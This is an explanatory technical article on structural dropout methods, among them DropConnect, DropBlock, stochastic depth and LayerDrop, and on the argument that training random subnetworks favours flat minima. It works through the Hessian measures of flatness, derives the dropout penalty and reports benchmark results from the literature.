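# Structural dropout and flat minima: how training random subnetworks regularises a neural network

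## Training a network and measuring how flat its solution is

Dropout switches off a random part of a neural network at every training step and uses the whole network after training. The original form removes single units, while structural dropout removes whole components, such as channels, attention heads, blocks or layers. Networks trained with dropout often make fewer errors on new data. A common explanation is that random removal steers training toward flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and that flat solutions do better on new data.

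### Weights, loss and overfitting

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights. The training loss, L(w), measures how far the network's outputs with weights w are from the right answers on a fixed set of examples. When the answer is a number, the usual loss is the squared difference between output and answer, averaged over the examples. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

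Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(w) gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and each step moves the weights the opposite way, from w to w − η∇L(w), where the learning rate η scales the step. Computing the gradient over all the examples at every step is slow, so each step normally estimates it from a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and its estimates match the true gradient only on average.

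The error that matters in use is the error on examples outside the training set. The generalisation gap is the difference between that error and the training error, and a network with a large gap has overfitted. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). They explained that a large network with limited data typically has many weight settings that fit the training set almost perfectly. Each setting makes different predictions on new data, and almost all of them do worse there than on the training data.

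Regularisation means measures against overfitting. The textbook version adds a penalty to the training loss L(w), for instance λ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ. Training then minimises L(w) + λ‖w‖², so a weight can grow only if this lowers the training loss by more than it raises the penalty. Dropout also regularises, but without an explicit penalty term in the code.

### One training step with dropout

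Take a layer of hidden units and a survival probability p, the chance that a given unit stays in the network. The drop rate is q = 1 − p. One step of training then runs as follows:

1. Draw a mask, an independent random choice for each unit that keeps it with probability p and removes it otherwise. The part of the network that remains is the subnetwork.
2. Multiply the output of every kept unit by 1/p.
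3. Run the training example through the subnetwork, compute the loss and its gradient, and update the weights. Weights that the subnetwork does not use get a gradient of zero.

The next training step uses a new mask. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) drew a separate mask for every example in a minibatch and averaged the gradients in *Dropout*, the fullest early description of the method. A network with n droppable units has 2ⁿ possible subnetworks, which share one set of weights, so training uses any particular one very rarely, if at all.

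The factor 1/p keeps each unit's average output the same. If a unit's output is 3 and p is 0.75, the next layer receives 4 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 3. The full network therefore needs no rescaling at test time. Srivastava and colleagues originally did not scale the outputs in training and instead multiplied the weights by p at test time. They note that the two versions are equivalent once the learning rate and initial weights are scaled to match.

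Sources define p differently. Srivastava and colleagues use it for the probability of keeping a unit. In *Dropout*, a documentation page for the software library PyTorch, p is the probability of zeroing a unit, and the kept outputs are multiplied by 1/(1 − p). In the formulas below, p is always the probability of keeping a unit, whatever letter the source uses.

Early experiments with dropout showed large improvements. MNIST is a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The best published result on it for a standard feedforward network without extra tricks was 160 test errors. Hinton and colleagues cut this to about 130 by dropping half of the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels. Srivastava and colleagues later reached 95 errors (0.95%) with a network of more than 65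 million weights. One would expect severe overfitting with over a thousand weights per training image.

Suppose the unit with output 3 feeds the network's output through a single weight of 1, and the correct answer is 3. The full network then outputs 3, so its squared loss is 0. With p = 0.75, the subnetwork keeps the unit and outputs 3/0.75 = 4 with probability 0.75, for a loss of 1, and drops it and outputs 0 with probability 0.25, for a loss of 9. The average over masks is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. This average is the effective loss, which training with dropout lowers on average. The dropout penalty is the effective loss minus the training loss of the full network, here 3 − 0 = 3.

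The gradient also varies from mask to mask. In the same example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is 8 when the unit is kept and 0 when it is dropped, while the derivative of the effective loss is their average over masks, 6. The dropout noise is the gradient on one sampled subnetwork minus the gradient of the effective loss, so here it is either +2 or −6. The noise averages to zero over masks, but it still moves the weights at each step.

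### The Hessian and two measures of flatness

The loss landscape is the training loss pictured as a height above every possible setting of the weights. Training moves downhill on it until it reaches a low point, where the gradient is close to zero. Near such a point the slope gives no information about the surroundings, and curvature takes over. For a small change δ in the weights,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ,

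where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in its direction. Two summaries of the Hessian recur in the literature on flatness. One is the largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. The other is the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

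These can disagree even with only two weights, a and b. We can see this by comparing two bowl-shaped losses that both have their minimum at a = b = 0.

| | L = 5a² + b² | L = 3.5a² + 3.5b² |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the Hessian | 10 and 2 | 7 and 7 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 10 | 7 |
| Trace | 12 | 14 |
| Rise in loss after a move of length 0.1, worst direction | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Rise in loss after a move of length 0.1, average direction | 0.03 | 0.035 |

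Which bowl is flatter depends on the measure, since the first has the smaller trace and the second has the smaller largest eigenvalue. A claim that one network is flatter than another therefore needs to name the measure used. As the last two rows show, the largest eigenvalue determines how much the loss rises under the worst small move, and the trace determines how much it rises on average. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proves a version of this for real training objectives. Among weight settings that minimise the loss, penalising the worst nearby loss favours those with a small largest eigenvalue, and penalising the average nearby loss favours those with a small trace.

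The Hessian of a real network is too large to write out in full. With 65 million weights, it would have about four quadrillion entries. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard alternatives. The Lanczos method approximates the eigenvalues numerically. Hutchinson's method estimates the trace with little computation, which is one reason many studies report the trace. Away from a true minimum, however, negative eigenvalues can cancel positive ones, so a small trace need not mean a flat region.

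### Many perfect fits

A network with more weights than training examples usually has many solutions that fit the training data equally well. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 with the answer 2. The weights (1, 1) fit it perfectly, and so do (2, 0) and every other pair on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first pair predicts 1 and the second predicts 2, and we can't tell from the training data which is better.

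Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that the same thing happens in general. Suppose a network with n weights, smooth activation functions and a squared loss is trained on d examples with one output each, where n is greater than d. Each example imposes one equation on the weights. If any weight settings give zero loss, they form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. Under mild conditions, the Hessian at each point on this surface, the zero-loss set, has d positive eigenvalues, and the other n − d are zero because moving along the surface doesn't change the loss. With several outputs per example, each output counts as an equation, so a network with 65 million weights trained on 60,000 images with ten outputs each would have a zero-loss set of about 64.4 million dimensions.

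Cooper also showed that, for a suitable class of smooth activation functions, the set is not empty when the last hidden layer of a feedforward network has at least as many units as there are examples. Practical networks are rarely that wide. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) states, without proof, the expectation that perfect fits exist at much smaller widths. For classifiers, a perfect fit means a loss close to zero, because cross-entropy stays above zero at any finite weights.

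Curvature can differ from one perfect fit to another. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and is trained with squared loss on the single example x = 1, y = 1. The loss is zero on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. At every point on this curve, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero and the other is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, ¼). Both points compute the same function of x, so the eightfold difference in curvature doesn't affect any prediction. Relative flatness, a measure that takes the size of the weights into account, is one response to this problem.

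Many settings of the weights can fit the data with zero loss, and which one a network reaches depends on how it is trained. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the starting point matters, and so does the algorithm. Wen and colleagues tested variants of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. They used a loss with four weights, two of which had to shrink to zero for the loss to vanish, while the other two set the position along the zero-loss set. Every run reached nearly zero loss quickly and then drifted slowly along the set. SAM computed on all the data at once settled where the largest eigenvalue was smallest, while SAM on one example at a time settled where the trace was smallest. It remains to be seen whether dropout produces a similar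 drift, and toward what.

### "Explicit" and "implicit" regularisation

Researchers commonly divide regularisation into implicit and explicit kinds. Wen and colleagues call a preference for some minima over others implicit if the loss function does not encode it, and explicit if it follows from minimising a regularised loss. Dropout does not fit neatly into either kind, because the programmer writes down the ordinary loss and adds random masks, but the masks change the loss that training lowers on average.

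Papers disagree on what to call that change in the average loss. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) calls it explicit and keeps "implicit" for the effect of the noise in the updates. *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (Hayou and Ayed, 2021), which studies dropping whole layers, also calls the added term explicit. *Implicit Regularization of Dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses "implicit regularization" for both the change in the average loss and a second term that grows with the learning rate.

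*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) derives the extra term for a linear network with one hidden layer and describes it as "an explicit instantiation of the implicit bias of dropout". *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Mianjy and Arora, 2019) calls the corresponding term the "explicit regularizer" but still refers to dropout's implicit bias. The confusion between "explicit" and "implicit" continues in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which lists dropout among the sources of implicit regularisation and estimates the penalty on squared weights that would best reproduce its effect.

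Taken at face value, the adjectives make some of these papers seem to contradict each other even though they describe the same term. To avoid this confusion, the following sections use only the names "dropout penalty" for the change in the average loss and "dropout noise" for the random part of each gradient.

### The account in four links

The explanation of dropout by flatness is a chain of four claims:

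1. Training random subnetworks changes the loss being minimised, from the training loss of the full network to the effective loss.
2. The effective loss and the dropout noise both favour flat regions of the landscape.
3. Networks trained with dropout are measurably flatter than the same networks trained without it.
4. This flatness is the reason why they do better on new data.

Hayou and Ayed state most of the chain in a single paragraph. They derive a penalty that contains second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's hidden layers, infer that the loss is also flat with respect to the weights, and cite experiments in which flat minima generalised better. Zhang and Xu make the corresponding argument for dropped neurons and add their own measurements. The fourth claim also appears outside the dropout literature. Omae and colleagues describe a widely recognised association between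 flat minima and good generalisation, but write that a comprehensive theory connecting the two is still lacking.

The claims need separate evidence. A penalty that favours flatness in theory may be too weak to matter in a real network. Some other effect of dropout could also cause both the flatter solution and the better generalisation, in which case the first three claims would be true but flatness would not be the reason the network generalises better.

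## What is dropped: single neurons, channels, blocks and whole layers

Dropout lowers the loss averaged over masks, so its effect depends on which masks training draws. A mask can remove a single neuron's output or a layer with millions of weights, and it can change with every example or stay the same for a whole minibatch. Some variants target overfitting, while others make very deep networks easier to train or produce networks that still work with some layers removed.

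### Single units and single weights

Node dropout, the original form, removes single units. Hinton and colleagues designed it to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only alongside several other specific units. Units that depend on each other this way may fit the training examples but fail on new ones. When each of the other units is missing half the time, a unit has to be useful in many different combinations to lower the loss. Srivastava and colleagues often got the best results by keeping half of the hidden units and 80% of the inputs.

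DropConnect removes single weights instead. A fully connected layer with weight matrix W and input v normally outputs a(Wv), where a is the activation function. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, replaced this with

a((M ⊙ W)v),

where M is a matrix of independent random zeros and ones with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Every unit stays in the network but receives a random selection of its inputs. Node dropout on the previous layer corresponds to an M with entire columns of zeros, because removing a unit removes all the weights that lead out of it.

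DropConnect also targets overfitting. Wan and colleagues tested it on MNIST using a network with two hidden layers of 800 rectified linear units. The test error was 1.62% with neither method, 1.28% with node dropout and 1.20% with DropConnect. With sigmoid units, node dropout did better than DropConnect (1.38% against 1.55%).

### Channels and patches of feature maps

A convolutional network applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position of an image. The filter produces a feature map, or channel, which is a grid of values showing where the filter's pattern occurs. Neighbouring values tend to be similar, which makes node dropout less effective.

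Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, found that node dropout slowed training but did not prevent overfitting in a network trained to locate human joints in photographs. They explain that when the mask removes one value and keeps its near-identical neighbour, the neighbour still contributes almost the same gradient to the filter's weights, so dropout does little more than lower the learning rate. Their solution, SpatialDropout, makes one random draw per channel and keeps or removes the whole feature map. It helped most on the smaller of their two datasets, which had about 4,000 training images.

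DropBlock, which Ghiasi, Lin and Le (2018) introduced in *DropBlock*, removes square patches of a feature map. The method picks random centres, sets a square of b × b values around each centre to zero, and scales up the remaining values. On a map of f × f values, each position where a full square fits becomes a centre with probability

γ = (1 − p)/b² × f²/(f − b + 1)².

The first factor accounts for the b² values that each patch removes, and the second for the positions too close to the edge to be centres. A 14 × 14 map with 7 × 7 patches and p = 0.9 has 64 possible centres and a γ of 0.00625, so it has 0.4 patches on average. These remove about 20 of the 196 values, or 10%. The true share is slightly smaller because patches can overlap.

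When b = 1, the formula gives γ = 1 − p, and DropBlock is the same as node dropout. When b = f, only one block centre fits, so DropBlock removes the whole channel with probability 1 − p, as SpatialDropout does. This equivalence assumes a separate mask for each channel, which Ghiasi and colleagues found worked better than one mask for all channels.

### Whole layers and the skip connection

Most networks would stop working if a layer were dropped. Suppose each layer computes y_l = Ψ_l(y_(l−1)), where y_(l−1) is the previous layer's output. Multiplying Ψ_l by zero makes y_l zero for every input, so the network's output no longer depends on the image. The gradient for all earlier layers is also zero, so they learn nothing from that step.

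A residual network, or ResNet, avoids this. Each of its blocks computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, which reaches the output directly through a skip connection. Stochastic depth, which Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, randomly removes the correction. In the notation of Hayou and Ayed, the update is

y_l = y_(l−1) + δ_l Ψ_l(y_(l−1)),

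where the mask value δ_l is 1 with survival probability p_l and 0 otherwise. When δ_l = 0, the block passes its input on unchanged. The gradient also passes through unchanged to earlier blocks. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that methods of this kind cannot drop layers without branches.

With two blocks, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + δ₁Ψ₁(y₀) + δ₂Ψ₂(y₀ + δ₁Ψ₁(y₀)).

The two masks give four subnetworks, one for each pair of mask values. The second block receives y₀ in some training steps and y₀ + Ψ₁(y₀) in others, so its weights have to give a useful correction for both inputs.

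Huang and colleagues wanted to train short networks and use deep ones, because very deep networks take a long time to train and their gradient can shrink to almost nothing before it reaches the early layers. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, stochastic depth cut the test error of a 110-layer ResNet from 6.41% to 5.25% and its training time from 20 hours 42 minutes to 15 hours 7 minutes. With 1,202 layers, the error was 6.67% without stochastic depth and 4.91% with it, which the paper reports as the lowest known at the time with moderate data augmentation. It was also the first time a network of more than 1,000 layers had improved on shallower ones on CIFAR-10. The method did not help on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. After 120 passes through the data, a 152-layer ResNet had an error of 21.98% with stochastic depth and 21.78%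 without it.

### Attention heads and transformer layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have skip connections. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in a text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Each part has its own skip connection. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights.

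*Scheduled DropHead* (2020) regularises transformers by dropping whole attention heads. It chooses independently at random whether to drop each head, sets the outputs of dropped heads to zero, and rescales the combined output to match its scale at test time. Each step therefore trains the layer to work with a random subset of its heads.

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) give a more general definition in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*. They start with a weight mask like DropConnect's, divide the weights into groups, and give all the weights in a group the same mask value. A group can be an attention head, a feed-forward matrix or a layer. In LayerDrop, the version they mainly study, each group is a whole transformer layer.

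LayerDrop trains a single deep transformer from which layers can later be deleted, without retraining, to fit the available memory or time. Fan and colleagues cut a 16-layer language model to 8 layers and got a perplexity of 20.78 on validation text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Further training only improved this to 20.56. Deleting every other layer worked almost as well as searching for the best layers to delete, but deleting consecutive layers did much more harm.

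LayerDrop also improved the full-size networks. In English-to-German translation, a transformer with 12 encoder layers set a new record of 30.2 BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Without LayerDrop, training at this depth diverged. The usual 6-layer encoder scored 29.3 without LayerDrop and 29.6 with it, so most of the gain came from the extra depth that LayerDrop made trainable. On the language modelling benchmark WikiText-103, LayerDrop lowered the perplexity of a 16-layer model from 18.7 to 18.3, and a 40-layer model reached 17.7. These experiments used a drop rate of 0.2 (p = 0.8).

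Implementations of layer dropping differ in how they rescale. Huang and colleagues leave a kept block's correction unchanged in training and multiply it by p_l, the probability of keeping the block, at test time. Standard dropout instead multiplies it by 1/p_l in training. According to Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, the published code for LayerDrop does neither. With that code, a block with a correction of 3 and a keep probability of 0.8 adds 2.4 on average in training but 3 in the full network, so the full network is not quite the average of the subnetworks used in training. Elhoushi and colleagues found that dividing by the keep probability in training kept the size of the activations stable across drop rates, which let them reuse the same learning rate.

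### The size of the dropped part

A network with n droppable parts has 2ⁿ subnetworks, so dropping larger parts, of which there are fewer, gives far fewer subnetworks. Srivastava and colleagues' MNIST network that made 95 errors had two hidden layers of 8,192 units each, and dropping those units gives 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ subnetworks, a number with almost 5,000 digits. LayerDrop on the 16-layer language model gives only 65,536, few enough for training to use many of them repeatedly.

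Removing a larger part also changes the network more. Ghiasi and colleagues compared dropping parts of several sizes from the same 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, using the best p they tried for each of node dropout, SpatialDropout and DropPath, which drops whole branches.

| Dropped part | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 76.51% |
| Single values (node dropout) | 76.80% |
| Whole branches (DropPath) | 77.10% |
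| Whole channels (SpatialDropout) | 77.41% |
| Patches of 7 × 7 values (DropBlock) | 78.13% |

The medium-sized patches did best, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because DropBlock also gained from dropping patches on the skip connections and raising the drop rate gradually. Node dropout and SpatialDropout did not drop anything on the skip connections.

Dropping small parts can also save less computation than dropping large ones. Fan and colleagues note that dropping attention heads does not make training faster, because the heads run in parallel. Dropping heads alone gave worse results on WikiText-103 than dropping whole layers, although combining the two helped.

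### One mask per example or per minibatch

Wan and colleagues drew a new DropConnect mask for every training example. They report that sharing one mask across a minibatch of 128 examples did not regularise enough. But separate masks use a lot of memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the masks for one such minibatch would take up 8 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers, or 256 megabytes with one bit per entry.

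Huang and colleagues instead drew one mask per minibatch, so a dropped block needs no computation in that step. Elhoushi and colleagues drew a separate mask for each text sequence in the minibatch. This can save the same share of computation if the program runs each layer only on the sequences whose masks keep it.

Sharing one mask across a minibatch gives the same effective loss as drawing a separate mask for each example, provided each example's loss depends only on that example and its mask. This is because each example has the same chance of getting any given mask either way. Batch normalisation breaks this condition because it rescales activations using statistics of the whole minibatch. When the condition holds, only the dropout noise differs. A step with a shared mask follows the gradient on a single subnetwork, while a step with separate masks averages gradients over as many as 128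 subnetworks, which reduces the noise. In a network without batch normalisation, a different effective loss therefore can't explain the weaker regularisation that Wan and colleagues saw with shared masks.

Omathil (2025) compares fresh and fixed masks in *PerNodeDrop*. The method draws a separate mask for each example and each connection. The original DropConnect did the same, but Omathil contrasts PerNodeDrop with common library versions of DropConnect that share one mask across the minibatch. In the fixed mode, PerNodeDrop draws a mask once and keeps it throughout training. This trains one sparse network, so it does not average the loss over many masks as ordinary dropout does. On CIFAR-10, fresh masks gave a lower validation loss (0.82 against 0.875 for the best runs), but on a text classification task, fixed masks did better (0.073 against 0.082).

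### Independent and correlated masks

Structural dropout keeps or drops all the weights in a channel or layer together, so their mask values are correlated. At a larger scale, the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer layer can be kept or dropped together using one random draw, or separately using two independent draws.

Suppose a transformer has 25 layers of two parts each, and p = 0.5. Training keeps 25 of the 50 parts on average, whether each part has its own independent draw or the two parts of a layer share one. Sharing draws reduces the number of possible subnetworks from 2⁵⁰ to 2²⁵, but raises the standard deviation of the number of kept parts from about 3.5 to 5.

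There is limited evidence on whether shared or separate draws work better. Fan and colleagues saw no large difference in fairly shallow networks and expected separate draws to work better in very deep ones. Elhoushi and colleagues found a small advantage for shared draws at a drop rate of 0.1. In a model with 271 million weights, the validation loss was 2.367 with shared draws and 2.377 with separate draws. In one with 503 million, the losses were 2.170 and 2.174. Both models had lower losses without any dropping than with either method.

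### Survival probabilities across depth and time

The simplest choice is a uniform survival probability, the same for every block. Huang and colleagues preferred a linear rule,

p_l = 1 − (l/L)(1 − p_L),

where L is the number of blocks and p_L is the survival probability of the last one. With p_L = 0.5, the network almost always keeps the first block and drops the last one half the time. Their reasoning was that early blocks extract simple features that all the later blocks use. On CIFAR-10, the linear rule consistently gave lower test errors than the uniform rule with the same p_L. The comparison does not isolate where the dropping happens, because with the same p_L the linear rule also drops fewer blocks overall.

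Survival probabilities can also change during training. Ghiasi and colleagues found that dropping many values from the start hurt early learning, so they gradually lowered the survival probability from 1 to its target. Elhoushi and colleagues recommend the opposite for large language models, starting with a high drop rate and lowering it over time. Like Huang and colleagues, they recommend higher drop rates for later layers. Any schedule that changes survival probabilities over time also changes the effective loss, because it changes the probabilities of the masks.

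### An example with 50 blocks

The 152-layer ResNet that Huang and colleagues trained on ImageNet has 50 residual blocks. Training can keep or drop each block, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible subnetworks, or about 1.13 quadrillion. The survival probability affects how often each one is sampled.

The depth of a subnetwork is the number of blocks it keeps. Its mean is the sum of the survival probabilities p_l, and if the draws are independent, its variance is the sum of p_l(1 − p_l). For 50 blocks with p = 0.5 each, the mean is 50 × 0.5 = 25 and the variance is 50 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5, so the standard deviation is about 3.54.

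| | p = 0.5 for all blocks | p = 0.8 for all blocks | Linear rule with p_L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible subnetworks | 2⁵⁰ | 2⁵⁰ | 2⁵⁰ |
| Mean depth | 25 | 40 | 37.25 |
| Standard deviation of depth | 3.54 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Chance of keeping all 50 blocks | 1 in 1.13 quadrillion | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 6.5 million |

At least 95% of draws keep between 18 and 32 blocks at p = 0.5, and between 35 and 45 blocks at p = 0.8. Training therefore almost never uses very shallow subnetworks or the full network, even though the full network makes the predictions afterwards.

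Hayou and Ayed show that, for a given mean depth, depth varies most when all layers have the same survival probability. For example, the linear rule gives a mean depth of 37.25 with a standard deviation of 2.91, while a uniform survival probability of 0.745 gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 3.08.

Training samples only a tiny share of the possible subnetworks. Ninety passes through ImageNet take about 840,000 steps with minibatches of 128 images. With one mask per minibatch, at most one subnetwork in 1.3 billion is sampled. The others still improve because they share weights with the sampled ones.

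### Pruning, expert routing and masked updates

Pruning permanently removes parts of a network, mainly to reduce the resources needed to run it. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) describes methods that prune before, during or after training. These methods usually score the parts first, for example by the size of their weights. Structured pruning removes whole units, channels or layers. Structural dropout instead removes parts at random during training and restores them for later steps, so the trained network keeps its full size.

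Dropout can prepare a network for pruning, as in LayerDrop. For a pruned network with r of N layers, Fan and colleagues suggest training with a survival probability of r/N, so that the average subnetwork has the intended size. Their networks tolerated more pruning than this rule implies. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) uses the same tolerance in ResNets to skip layers after deployment.

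A mixture-of-experts model also uses only part of its weights for each input, but a learned gating network chooses the active parts, called experts, based on the input, both during and after training. Ordinary structural dropout uses a random mask that does not depend on the input and is removed at test time. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 2012 that making the dropout probabilities a learned function of the input would turn dropout into a kind of mixture of experts.

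One can also mask only the weight update. The full network then computes the output, loss and gradient, and the mask stops some of the weights from changing. DropConnect masks both the update and the forward pass, so its loss is that of a subnetwork.

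## The average loss over subnetworks and the penalty inside it

Write L(w) for the training loss of the full network, as before, and L(w; m) for that of the subnetwork that mask m leaves. With E_m for the average over masks, the effective loss and the dropout penalty are

L_eff(w) = E_m[L(w; m)] and R(w) = L_eff(w) − L(w).

Computing the average loss or the penalty directly would mean running every subnetwork on every example, which is infeasible with 2⁵⁰ subnetworks. An exact formula exists for dropout on the last hidden layer. For other layers there are only approximations, and most assume that dropping a part changes the network only slightly, which is doubtful when the part is a whole layer.

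### An exact formula for the last hidden layer

Suppose unit j of the last hidden layer has activation h_j and connects to a single output through weight a_j. Its contribution to the output is o_j = a_j h_j, and the output f is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. Dropout multiplies each contribution by 1/p with probability p and by 0 otherwise. It is convenient to write this factor as 1 + η_j, where η_j is (1 − p)/p with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p. Then η_j averages zero, and its square averages

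p × ((1 − p)/p)² + (1 − p) = (1 − p)/p.

With half the squared error as the loss and y as the right answer, the loss under a mask is

½(f − y + Σ_j η_j o_j)² = ½(f − y)² + (f − y) Σ_j η_j o_j + ½(Σ_j η_j o_j)².

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss. The second averages zero over masks. In the third, the products η_i η_j of different units also average zero, because the draws are independent, so only the squares remain. The penalty is

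R = (1 − p)/(2p) × Σ_j o_j²,

averaged over the training examples. Zhang and Xu prove this formula, which holds at any drop rate. Without the ½ in the loss, the factor is (1 − p)/p. For the single unit with output 3 and p = 0.75 in the earlier example, this gives ⅓ × 9 = 3, as before.

Suppose the contributions of two neurons must sum to 1, with p = 0.5. Contributions of (1, 0) and (½, ½) both fit perfectly without dropout, but the penalty is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first and 0.5 × (¼ + ¼) = 0.25 for the second. Averaging the loss over the masks gives the same values. With (1, 0), the output is either 0 or 2, and the loss is 0.5 in both cases. With (½, ½), half of the masks keep exactly one neuron and give the right answer, while the other half have a loss of 0.5. The penalty thus favours spreading the output over many neurons, and with n equal contributions it falls to 1/(2n).

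Structural dropout changes this, because all the neurons in a dropped part share one draw. The same derivation then gives

R = (1 − p)/(2p) × Σ_g (Σ_{j in g} o_j)²,

where g runs over the parts. Contributions within a part add up before squaring. If the two neurons with contributions (½, ½) belong to the same channel, they cost 0.5, as much as a single neuron doing all the work. Only spreading the work across channels lowers the penalty.

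### The second-order formula for other layers

When dropout acts on an earlier layer, later layers transform the masked values, so the output is no longer a simple sum. Wei and colleagues approximate the penalty for this case. Let h be the activations of one hidden layer, and let ℓ(h) be the function that combines everything after that layer, including the loss.

1. Dropout changes each activation from h_j to h_j + δ_j, where δ_j = η_j h_j.
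2. To second order, the loss becomes ℓ(h + δ) ≈ ℓ(h) + Σ_j s_j δ_j + ½ Σ_i Σ_j C_ij δ_i δ_j, where s_j is the slope of the loss in activation j and C is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the activations.
3. Averaging over masks removes the slope term, because δ_j averages zero, and the products with i ≠ j, because the draws are independent. The square δ_j² averages h_j² (1 − p)/p.

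This leaves

R ≈ (1 − p)/(2p) × Σ_j h_j² C_jj.

A unit's penalty is large if the unit is strongly active and the loss curves sharply in its activation, and zero if its activation is zero. For the last hidden layer with half the squared error, C_jj equals a_j², and the formula reduces to the exact one. If dropout acts on several layers with independent masks, the penalty is the sum of one such term per layer. The formula penalises curvature with respect to the activations, and whether this also makes the loss flat with respect to the weights is a separate question.

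Wei and colleagues write the factor in terms of the drop rate q as q/(q − 1), which is negative for every q between 0 and 1. The correct factor is q/(1 − q), which equals (1 − p)/p. Their definition of the mask has the same sign error, which would make η_j average −2q instead of the zero that the derivation requires.

The curvature matrix splits into two parts,

C = JᵀH_out J + M.

J describes how each output responds to each activation, and H_out is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. M contains the curvature of the outputs, weighted by the slope of the loss in each output. If the loss is convex in the outputs, meaning that it never curves downward, the part containing J and H_out cannot make the penalty negative. Squared error and cross-entropy both meet this condition. M can have either sign, so Wei and colleagues leave it out to keep the penalty non-negative. With squared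 error, M is zero at a perfect fit because the slope of the loss is zero there.

For cross-entropy, the diagonal entries of H_out are π_k(1 − π_k), where π_k is the probability that the network assigns to class k. An entry is 0.25 when π_k is 0.5 and about 0.01 when π_k is 0.99. The penalty therefore discourages unstable scores most strongly for classes with intermediate probabilities.

The expansion assumes small changes, but dropping an activation changes it by 100%. Wei and colleagues respond that the next layer adds up many activations, so the individual changes partly cancel. For example, if a unit adds up 400 activations of 1 with p = 0.5, the sum averages 400 with a standard deviation of 20, or 5%. The argument is weaker for structural dropout because this cancellation needs many independent draws. If the 400 activations form four channels of 100 and dropout removes whole channels,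 the standard deviation is 200, half of the sum.

Wei and colleagues checked the formula on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained with node dropout at q = 0.5 on a text corpus of about 890,000 words and symbols. The true penalty averaged 0.053, and the formula underestimated it by 0.009, so it captured more than 80% of the penalty.

### The penalty for dropping whole layers

Hayou and Ayed derived the corresponding formula for stochastic depth. They multiply every block's correction by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, to keep the activations from growing with depth. They do not rescale the kept blocks to make up for the missing ones.

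If the loss is approximately quadratic in the mask values δ_l, its average over masks is its value at the average mask, plus half the variance of each δ_l times the second derivative of the loss in δ_l. The variance of δ_l is p_l(1 − p_l), so

L_eff ≈ L̄ + 1/(2L) × Σ_l p_l(1 − p_l) g_l.

Here L̄ is the loss of the average network, which multiplies each block's correction by p_l, as Huang and colleagues do at test time. The sum therefore measures the penalty relative to the average network, rather than to a network with every block at full strength.

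The factor g_l depends on what Hayou and Ayed call the information discrepancy of layer l. It estimates how much the network's output would change without that layer, based on how fast the output changes as δ_l starts to fall from 1. To get g_l, they square this change and weight it by the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The more the output depends on a layer, the more that layer adds to the penalty.

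The factor p_l(1 − p_l) is largest at 0.5, and Hayou and Ayed conclude that, for fixed network weights, the penalty is greatest when every layer survives half the time. The factor (1 − p)/p in the formulas with rescaling instead keeps growing as p falls. The two factors differ only because they multiply different measures of a block's contribution. A block with correction z contributes c = pz to the average network, so (1 − p)/p × c² equals p(1 − p)z². If training enlarges the corrections to make up for a low survival probability, the penalty can keep growing as p falls below 0.5.

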